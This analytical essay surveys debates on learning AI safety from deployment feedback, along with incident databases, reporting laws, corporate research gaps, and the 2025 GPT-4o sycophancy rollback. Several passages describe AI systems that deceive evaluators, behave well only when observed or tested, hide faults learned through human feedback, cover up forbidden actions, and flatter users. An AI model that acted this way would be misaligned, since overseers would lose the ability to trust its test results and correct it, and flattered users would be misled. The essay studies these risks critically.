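Wentworth argues against relying on clear feedback. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If all of AI's dangers show up this way, he says, people will probably deal with them. He argues that catastrophe is most likely where this process fails, so people who want to prevent it should concentrate on those cases.

Wentworth has shown where the remaining risk lies, but the last step of the argument also needs the premise that effort would achieve the most there. That premise could be false, because without feedback researchers may spend years on methods that don't work. Kahneman and Klein's evidence is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

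His historical example is leaded petrol. The lead made engines run more smoothly, as its makers intended, but the harm to people was not obvious and took a long time to appear. Catching it in advance would have required a large-scale test lasting decades, and the public's use of leaded petrol was in effect that test.

One objection to Wentworth's comparison is that anything capable of driving humanity extinct would surely be more obvious, because people notice dead bodies. He answers that the immediate cause of a disaster can be obvious while the conditions that made it possible are not. He says that lead made people more stupid and aggressive, and that something worse could do the same slowly enough to escape attention. He doesn't think this particular scenario is very likely.

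The example shows that a product can succeed by its makers' own measures and still do enormous harm, but not that the harm was impossible to discover. Better engine tests would never have found it, but scientists eventually did by studying people and their surroundings, and governments banned the fuel. In the case of the man with the companion chatbot, user ratings have the same limitation as engine tests.

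Wentworth also worries that training can stop complaints by making faults harder to notice. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages and ends up with software that fails silently. He thinks RLHF has a similar effect because it rewards whatever looks good to people, and so favours faults that people systematically overlook, even in a system too weak to plan deception. He accepts that large organisations have always hidden problems from themselves without destroying the world, but thinks this is only because the world was hard to destroy with twentieth-century technology.

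Some developers share part of this concern. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, suggests that developers may want to avoid training a system against the monitor that watches it, since the system could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Google DeepMind still plans to train on human judgement, improved with AI help.

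*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) collects cases where something like this has happened. In one, a simulated robot being trained with human feedback to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. In another, the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant in isolation and deleting any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it.

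Researchers noticed the problems in both of these cases, which are usually told as warnings. Ofria's test failed completely, and he found out because he was also watching how fast the whole population reproduced, a second measurement that the organisms had not adapted to. It would be harder to find such a measurement for a system that could work out what researchers were likely to check.

### Why a good test result may mean little

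In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety were more like car safety. A crash test gives a fair idea of what happens in a real crash, and if testing misses a fault, the maker can recall the cars after a handful of accidents. He gives four reasons why AI may be different.

He names one of them after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators exposed his doping years later. Suppose a developer changes how it trains a system and then sees fewer cases of deception. The same drop could have occurred because the system became more honest, because it became better at deceiving people, or because it learned to predict when it would get caught and now deceives people only when it wouldn't.

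Another problem is named after King Lear, whose daughters flattered him while he was dividing up his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. A developer can likewise observe an AI system only while people still control it. Hogarth and colleagues would call this a wicked environment, because the setting where people can learn differs from the one that matters most. Karnofsky compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which switched on their emissions controls in laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. He guesses that regulators caught the company through road tests and by understanding the device it used to cheat. The equivalent of a road test for an AI system would be to give it a real chance to take power, which nobody can do safely.

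Karnofsky's third reason applies less now than it did in 2022. He wrote then that AI systems were too limited to show the deception he feared, so studying it was like researching human medicine with only mice, though he expected this to be temporary. Lindsey reports that models have since tried to cover up forbidden actions, which gives researchers real cases to study. His last reason, that methods which work on systems of roughly human ability may fail on far more capable ones, still applies.

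Most of Karnofsky's argument concerns harm that an AI hides. The lonely man's chatbot isn't trying to pass a test, and a researcher who asked him about his friends would probably get an honest answer. Epidemiologists know how to work on the obstacles to measuring dependence, such as delay and cost. The argument is therefore much stronger for deception than for dependence.

Christiano argues that people can learn about deception even if they fail to learn about it from products in use. He broadly agrees that they may have to get some things right the first time it matters, but thinks they can learn beforehand by planting faults in a model, training one to have a known bad habit, or checking whether a method recovers facts they already know. He sees the real difficulty as institutional, because nothing forces a company to finish this work before it builds the next system. Korzekwa accepts that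 rules modelled on product safety may be useful early on, as long as they aren't the whole plan.

### Whether solving visible problems speeds up deployment

Dai's argument concerns legible problems, by which he means problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand. He assumes that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see serious unsolved problems. Solving those problems therefore leads to earlier deployment, which leaves less time to work on the problems that leaders don't see. The argument doesn't depend on clear feedback misleading anyone.

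Suppose visible problems will take four years to solve and obscure ones six. The company deploys once the visible problems are solved, which is two years too early. If more researchers join the visible work and finish it in two years, the company deploys four years too early. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little to prevent human extinction, or may even make it more likely. Making an obscure problem obvious to leaders would be almost as good as solving it, because they would then wait to deploy.

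Dai's critics mainly reply that leaders don't wait. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Some evidence also supports Dai, since OpenAI held back GPT-2 and withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of seeing a problem. But both decisions were cheap compared with halting the development of advanced AI, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do with far more money at stake.

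This reply weakens Dai's remedy along with his warning. If leaders ignore problems they can see, solving those problems won't speed up deployment much, and making obscure problems visible won't slow it down. Dai has suggested that the most important obscure problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't rely only on the problems they can see. Correcting that mistake would help with leaders who overlook hidden risks, but not with those who accept them knowingly.

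Other critics distrust any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. They say that solving a real problem is good in itself, and that anyone worried about the response should work on the response. Dai answers that people who build more powerful AI could defend their work the same way, since everyone wants AI that is both capable and safe. But his conclusion holds at most for someone who cares mainly about extinction. A coding assistant that stops deleting people's files has helped those people whatever happens later, and a regulator responsible for ordinary harms should give that benefit full weight.

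Another version of the worry is that work that solves visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, with RLHF as the main example. This would be a more serious objection to starting with clear feedback, because it doesn't depend on leaders and would apply even if no company released anything sooner.

### The same dispute in policy

Governments face a similar choice about how much evidence to require before they act. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar language when he vetoed an AI safety bill.

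Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard of evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched it and never published a report on what went wrong. Some effects are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler bias remains in the words and ideas it associates with that group. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

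Casper and colleagues treat two kinds of rule differently. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while *process* regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, protection for whistleblowers and reports on how systems are used after release. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the European Union had a rule requiring such reports in February 2025.

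The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues count Narayanan and Kapoor among the advocates of waiting for evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that seek it out. The two sides still disagree about which rules count as highly committal and how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues consider the burden small, partly because leading developers have already promised to do much of what the paper proposes, but give no figures.

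Process rules don't automatically reveal harms that are hard to see, because incident reports leave out whatever nobody noticed. Requiring a company to follow a sample of users for two years would help more, but it would also cost more than incident reporting.

### Severe risks and the evidence dilemma

Shah and colleagues take a middle position. For most risks they favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and tightening the safeguards that turn out to matter. They note that early rules can backfire, and cite US airline deregulation as a case that brought economic benefits without making flying less safe.

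Shah and colleagues make an exception for *severe harm*, meaning an incident that significantly harms humanity, because such an incident is too harmful to wait for. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by calculation. But precautions taken before there is much evidence are more likely to be useless or counterproductive. Shah and colleagues call this tradeoff the *evidence dilemma*, a term from Bengio and colleagues.

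They propose preparing now for risks that foreseeable improvements in AI could bring, and deferring more speculative ones until there is more evidence. This relies on an assumption they call approximate continuity. If computing power and research effort grow gradually, they expect no sudden large jump in what AI can do, so researchers should see a deferred risk coming. They allow that progress could be fast, and hope that if AI speeds up its own development, it will speed up safety research as well.

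This is a reasonable plan for dangerous capabilities, which developers can test for. It fits dependence less well. Shah and colleagues exclude from severe harm anything that happens regularly, and they leave gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI, outside the paper because it needs its own approach. Ordinary dependence would therefore fall under "observe and mitigate", which is weak here because dependence is hard to observe. The makers of leaded petrol could have followed the same policy by monitoring engines, and missed the harm to people's health. Faster research wouldn't remove the delay either. If a friendship takes two years to lapse, researchers studying new users would still have to wait two years to see it happen.

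### What evidence could settle

Several steps in these arguments are empirical, although people often defend them with analogies.

| Claim | Who relies on it | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods developed on visible faults also work on hidden ones | Christiano | Develop a method on visible faults, then score it on faults that another team planted |
| Good behaviour learned from quick feedback lasts | Ngo | Train versions of a chatbot on short-term ratings and compare their users a year later |
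| Training on visible signs hides faults | Wentworth | Plant known faults, train against complaints and count how many faults remain |
| Organisations try AI first where mistakes are cheap | Narayanan and Kapoor | Dates of adoption, ranked by how much harm a failure could do |
| Leaders wait for visible problems to be solved | Dai | How often companies delay a release over a known problem, and how soon they release after fixing it |
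| Process rules are cheap and informative | Casper and colleagues | Costs of compliance, and how many harms the reports reveal that nobody knew about |
| AI abilities don't jump suddenly | Shah and colleagues | Test results for successive models, set against the computing power and research behind them |

Some of these claims would be much easier to study than others. A laboratory could plant faults and count them within weeks. Dai's claim is harder to study because companies rarely explain why they delayed a release, and the decision that matters most to him may happen only once.

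All of this evidence still wouldn't settle some other disagreements. Someone who thinks a small chance of extinction outweighs every ordinary harm will draw different priorities from the same facts than a regulator who has complaints to handle. And when evidence on a proposed rule is limited, someone still has to decide whether its supporters must prove the harm or the companies must disprove it.

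## What the public record contains: incidents, legal reports and research papers

Outsiders learn about AI failures mainly from three public databases. Volunteers and editors maintain two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the third, which gathers cases automatically. All three rely heavily on news, so they usually record a harm only after the press has reported it. Company filings, mandatory reports and published research cover some of what the news misses, but they also have gaps.

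### How a case becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation's shared accident records, which help the industry avoid repeating accidents. Anyone can submit a report, but few people do. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by 2026. Most contributors pass on articles about failures that they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts. Editors then decide whether each article describes an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. They also group articles about the same event, and by 2026 they had recorded 1,460 incidents.

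The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. An event counts as an incident if it led to harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could have. The monitor had 9,218 incidents, six times as many as the AI Incident Database, but it had not necessarily found six times as much harm. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a case that returns to the news when a family sues can appear more than once. It also picks up articles about trends that describe no particular case.

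Neither method collects much information from the companies involved. In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and from organisations that use their systems. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had an official response. They agree with critics that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for other developers to avoid the same mistake.

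So the databases are also a poor record of deployments with clear feedback. Failures get into them by being newsworthy, whether or not the feedback was quick and traceable. The programmer whose invoice function came out a cent too low would never appear in them, because no journalist would write about her, but a faked video of a politician gets an entry even if nobody can find out who made it. The databases are skewed, but that is weak evidence that a preference for clear feedback caused the skew.

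### Harms without a date

AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The AI Incident Database also requires an event, but not a sudden one. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 499 incidents from the two databases and warns that harms which build up without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear there. Its examples include psychological addiction, isolation, and the loss of critical thinking through over-reliance.

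Even if an editor knew about the man with the companion chatbot, his case would be hard to enter as an incident. His friendships lapsed over a year, so there is no single event or date to record.

The definition could also distort conclusions about who gets hurt. In most of the 499 incidents, the people harmed had not used the AI system themselves. Malicious use, such as fraud with a cloned voice, contributed to 198 incidents, more than any other cause. Li and colleagues conclude that users get most of the benefits of generative AI while other people bear most of the harm. But they add that cumulative harms may fall largely on users, which could change the balance. Their conclusion is probably right about sudden harms, but it hasn't been shown to hold for harm in general.

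The public record does sometimes include slow harms. One entry in the AI Incident Database is based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a companion app, and the event it records is the warning itself. A slow harm can enter the database this way once an institution has noticed it and spoken up, but the database doesn't detect the harm first.

### A count of harm to children

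*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* shows how these rules affect one set of cases, 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor (1,143), AIAAIC (141) and the AI Incident Database (47). Two researchers gave each incident one code for the harm to the child, one for any wider harm to society and one for the main failure behind it.

To check the coding, the researchers compared their independent judgements on 150 randomly chosen incidents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. By convention, firm conclusions need at least 0.80, so the counts below are approximate.

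| Harm to the child (selected) | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Sexualisation | 316 |
| Sexual exploitation | 131 |
| Addiction or compulsive use | 79 |
| Self-harm | 69 |
| Declining health | 66 |
| Emotional distress | 36 |

The two sexual harms make up a third of all incidents, and addiction or compulsive use makes up 6%. Dependence looks more prominent in the codes for failures, which describe what was wrong with the product rather than what happened to the child. The main failure in 146 incidents was overreliance or a design that misleadingly makes the system seem human.

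Even in a famous case, dependence can go uncounted as a harm. A fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after a relationship of several months with a Character.AI chatbot. The researchers coded harms by outcome, so they recorded this one as loss of life, and the months of attachment appear only in the code for the failure.

According to the study, its ranking should not be read as evidence that sexualisation outweighs dependency, because slow harms are probably under-counted. The study also contains no child's own account, because every case came through a journalist, a lawyer, a regulator or someone else. These are good reasons to distrust the ratio of 447 sexual harms to 79 cases of addiction, but they don't establish the true ratio. Dependence could be far more common than the sexual harms, or it could still be less common.

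Lawmakers have acted on the harm that tops this list. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes a European ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban may have little to do with incident counts, because such images are an obvious target, but it does help that everyone can see what the harm is.

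### What companies tell their investors

Comparing company filings with harms that are already public is one way to measure a later stage of selection. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether these descriptions cover the harms that AI systems later cause.

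The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two Claude models labelled the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings, using the same list of 24 types of risk. A human coder agreed closely with the main model on samples of both. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, no company involved had mentioned the incident's type of risk either before or after it.

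The gap depended on the kind of harm. Filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of *system failures*, such as false outputs and security holes, but only 2% of *social system harms*, such as damage to the news media or concentration of power. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk.

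A few unusual companies don't explain the gap. Before the incidents happened, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk behind 66% of its system failures and Microsoft had done so for 60%, but neither had disclosed the type of risk behind any of its social system harms.

The omission doesn't seem to be a failure to notice the harm, since the Turkish outlets could measure their lost traffic and the case was already in a public database. Allmendinger and colleagues think money explains it better, because a harm spread across society rarely gives any one person a claim against the company and so costs the company little. They observed filings, not costs, so they can't confirm this. But a company with that incentive would leave out such harms even with perfect information about them.

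Overreliance and unsafe use fall in between, and more than half of these incidents are missing from the filings. Tesla warns investors about its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclose little about similar risks from their chatbots. This difference fits the financial explanation, since a crash quickly leads to recalls and lawsuits.

Disclosure has also improved. The share of incidents whose type of risk was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For incidents in which AI discriminated against groups or produced toxic content about them, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. For social system harms, it barely changed, from 99% to 96%. Subtle bias is also hard to measure, so the skew is not permanent for every harm that is hard to measure.

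However, a match is weak evidence of quality. It requires only that a filing mention the general type of risk, and companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The study also leaves out companies that had no filings, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Two counts of chatbots and self-harm

One private harm has been estimated without relying on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues' figures for US users' conversations about suicide and self-harm, mentioned earlier, come from usage data. The team also searched two databases for individual cases. In the table, a chatbot is counted as failing if it encouraged self-harm or didn't discourage it.

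| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases, AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases, OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations where the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Nearly all the individual cases ended in suicide or other physical harm, while the estimate includes every bad response, whatever the user did next. Nobody knows how many of the 4 million responses affected anyone. But the databases can't be used to count bad responses, because they contain only a few of every million.

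Even the databases' totals depend on who publishes what. An automated tally of affected conversations in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that each describe many cases, one of which repeats an OpenAI statement about its users.

Mengesha and colleagues multiplied several figures to get their estimate. They took the number of people who used ChatGPT each week, assumed that 18% were in the US, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation in any week, a rate that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20%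 in August and September, and 8% from October.

The failure rate of 0.60 for 2024 is therefore an input rather than a result. The 0.33 rate for 2025 is an average over the three periods, weighted toward the later months because more people were using chatbots by then.

Each step adds an assumption:

- The 0.15% rate, published in October 2025, holds for both years, for US users and for people who use other companies' chatbots.
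- Other chatbots respond as well or badly as ChatGPT and improved at the same time.
- Ordinary conversations go wrong as often as the "challenging" ones in OpenAI's tests. If those were harder than average, the estimate is too high.
- Each person counted has one relevant conversation a week. Someone who has several makes the estimate too low, while a conversation that runs into a second week counts twice.

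The assumption about other chatbots matters more in 2025, because OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. It also doesn't account for how companion apps differ. They have fewer users, but they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users instead of challenging them.

Annual totals hide a reversal. The same inputs give the number of failed conversations in a single week at the start and end of the period:

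$$\text{January 2024: } 34\text{m} \times 0.0015 \times 0.60 \approx 31{,}000$$

$$\text{December 2025: } 243\text{m} \times 0.0015 \times 0.08 \approx 29{,}000$$

Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by December it had returned to about its starting level, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots. Most of the year's failures happened before August. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect a rise and fall within a year.

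The December figure depends heavily on the chatbots used by the other 40% of people, though. If those chatbots had not improved and still failed 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would be 29% instead of 8%, and the weekly number would be about 105,000. So the estimate is fairly good evidence that the failure rate fell, but much weaker evidence of how many failures remain.

It also corrects the impression from the individual cases that the problem had tripled. But this was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish its figures and because this failure is visible in a transcript. The companion user's lost friendships are not visible in a transcript or covered by published figures.

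### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, because they don't depend on press coverage. The main reporting requirements are in two articles of the European Union's AI Act and two US state laws.

| Law | Who must report | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies behind high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Within 15 days, sooner for the gravest |
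| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control, some deception | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Leading AI developers | Similar to California | Within 72 hours |

An amendment to the European rules, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delays the requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few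 reports before those dates.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment will also make the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office will receive some serious-incident reports too, which could make patterns easier to spot. Under the original Act, reports went to different authorities and nobody was required to combine them.

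New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the state amended it to match California's more closely. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no other jurisdiction required reports specific to AI, but Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count China and South Korea among those that do. They probably define an incident differently. China's rules require companies to report "illegal content" and to give users a way to complain, which is quite different from a duty to report harm.

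Most harms that are hard to see fall outside these laws. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A user's severe depression might qualify, but a lost friendship would not. Under Article 73, the duty to report also depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The maker of a companion chatbot can seldom show such a link for a single user, even if a study of thousands of users could.

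The Act separately requires companies to monitor high-risk systems and the most powerful models after release, which they could in principle use to look for slow harms. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the Act nor the accompanying code of practice specifies how to analyse the data, so a company could comply by counting complaints.

Deception is an exception, since California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The duty applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's amended law probably covers similar cases. Legislators can evidently write a rule for a hidden harm before injuries accumulate, but a developer still can't report deception it fails to detect.

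The authorities don't have to publish individual reports, so the public record may still consist mostly of news stories even if regulators learn much more.

### What researchers choose to study

Published research could make up for a poor record of incidents if researchers looked for the missing harms. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, with help from a language model. Corporate safety research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release.

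They also searched titles and abstracts for topics where real-world use carries high stakes, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics appeared in 4% of corporate papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of academic ones (217 of 3,578), with credit for joint papers divided among institutions. Both figures are shares of all generative-AI papers, not of safety papers, so low numbers were likely anyway.

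The breakdown by topic is more informative. The figures below put their counts in terms of every 1,000 papers from each group.

| Topic | Corporate, per 1,000 | Academic, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addictive features | 4 | 4 |

Companies gave about twice as much attention as universities to errors that someone can check against a right answer, and about a third as much to misinformation, whose effects are diffuse. This pattern fits the idea that companies favour clear feedback, but it also fits the idea that they study whatever makes customers leave. Neither explains the last row, because universities neglected persuasion and addictive features just as much, even though they have no product to protect. The comparison covers only 6 corporate papers and 16 academic ones,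 so a few more could change it.

Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on the relationships people form with AI. However, their search for behavioural topics used words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", so it would have missed a paper about loneliness or emotional attachment that used none of the search terms. The sample also excluded psychologists at other universities and anything published after March 2025. The study is good evidence that the institutions closest to the technology published little on dependence, but it can't show that nobody studied it.

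### What developers evaluate and what they leave to others

Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, and outsiders often run their own tests later. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, most of them independent. It scores the detail given on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 means no evaluation, and 3 means enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

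Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside studies scored 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method, which gave a developer's report 0 for every topic it left out but found outside studies by searching for those topics. The comparison still shows which topics developers skip. Only about 8% of their reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders could rarely supply the missing information because the companies hold it.

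Ten interviews with developers suggest several causes. One participant said that sensitive content gets more attention because people know better how to measure it. This supports the idea that researchers favour clear feedback. Another said evaluations happen if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Environmental costs help test these explanations. Developers can calculate the energy used to train a model much more easily than the model's effect on friendships, and several used to publish energy figures. Reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although the measurements had not become harder. One interviewee said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies didn't want to look bad. Clearer feedback would not have closed this gap, because companies chose not to publish.

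Dependence isn't among the seven topics. Reuel and colleagues covered only properties of a model that developers can usually test without knowing how people will use it, and left effects on people and society to other research. That was a reasonable choice for a study of release reports, but as a result even a large survey of neglected topics doesn't show whether anyone measures dependence.

### If the research happens before release

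Published corporate safety papers concentrate on work done before release, but the worry about clear feedback assumes that developers learn about safety mainly from systems in use. If the papers reflect what companies know, a preference for deployments with clear feedback can't be the main reason for the gaps in that knowledge.

Published papers may not reflect what companies learn from deployments, however. Strauss and colleagues note that companies hold detailed logs of real use and have legal and commercial reasons to keep them private. OpenAI explained how user ratings had affected GPT-4o only after an update to the model went wrong in public. Companies could be learning a great deal from deployments while publishing mostly laboratory work, in which case a count of papers, like a count of incidents, would miss what goes unreported.

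Laboratory work can also favour clear feedback. A set of test questions gives a score within minutes, but Strauss and colleagues point out that such tests are limited to failures researchers already know how to measure. The worry then applies to any preference for what is easy to score, before or after release, so moving research from deployments to laboratories wouldn't help.

Research done before release can reveal more about deception than about dependence. Strauss and colleagues regard the focus on models' possible autonomy as a distraction from present harms. Someone worried about deception could find the same figures reassuring, since researchers can plant a deceptive habit in a model and look for it before release. Dependence takes months to develop in real users, so a company that does most of its safety research before release will learn little about it.

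## Conversation logs and user ratings

Chatbot developers can find harms in their conversation logs without depending on most of the reporting chain, but someone still has to read the logs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. Developers therefore rely on users' ratings or use AI models to read the conversations.

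### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how ratings can mislead a developer. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a *reward signal*, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

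OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI wrote this a week after the release and called it an early assessment, so it doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

Most of the evidence before release was favourable:

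| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users. The only evidence against releasing the update was therefore the experts' impressions, and several experts were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

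The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it after widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI had also watched early usage and internal signals over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. Restoring the old version then took about a day.

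The fault was easy to notice because it was crude and arrived all at once. Users could remember how ChatGPT had talked the week before and compare examples. If the same shift had been spread over the five major updates GPT-4o had received since launch, users would have had no obvious change to point to, and each small step would probably have won its A/B test.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It also promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. This last change could catch faults that are less familiar than sycophancy, but only if managers are willing to overrule good A/B results because of a hunch. The experts' hunch was right in this case, but one success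 doesn't show how often they worry about updates that turn out to be harmless.

In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. None of the promised changes clearly fixes this. A volunteer trial could fix it if it lasted months, but OpenAI did not say how long its trials would be.

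### Reading 1.5 million conversations

Developers can also examine conversations without using ratings. Sharma and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

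They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It could pressure her into ranking economic growth above the nature she cares about, which would distort her value judgement. Or it could write a public comment for her that misstates her position, so her action would no longer express her values.

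A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic published the severe rates in a summary of the research:

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 1 in 1,300 |
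| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically lets Claude decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
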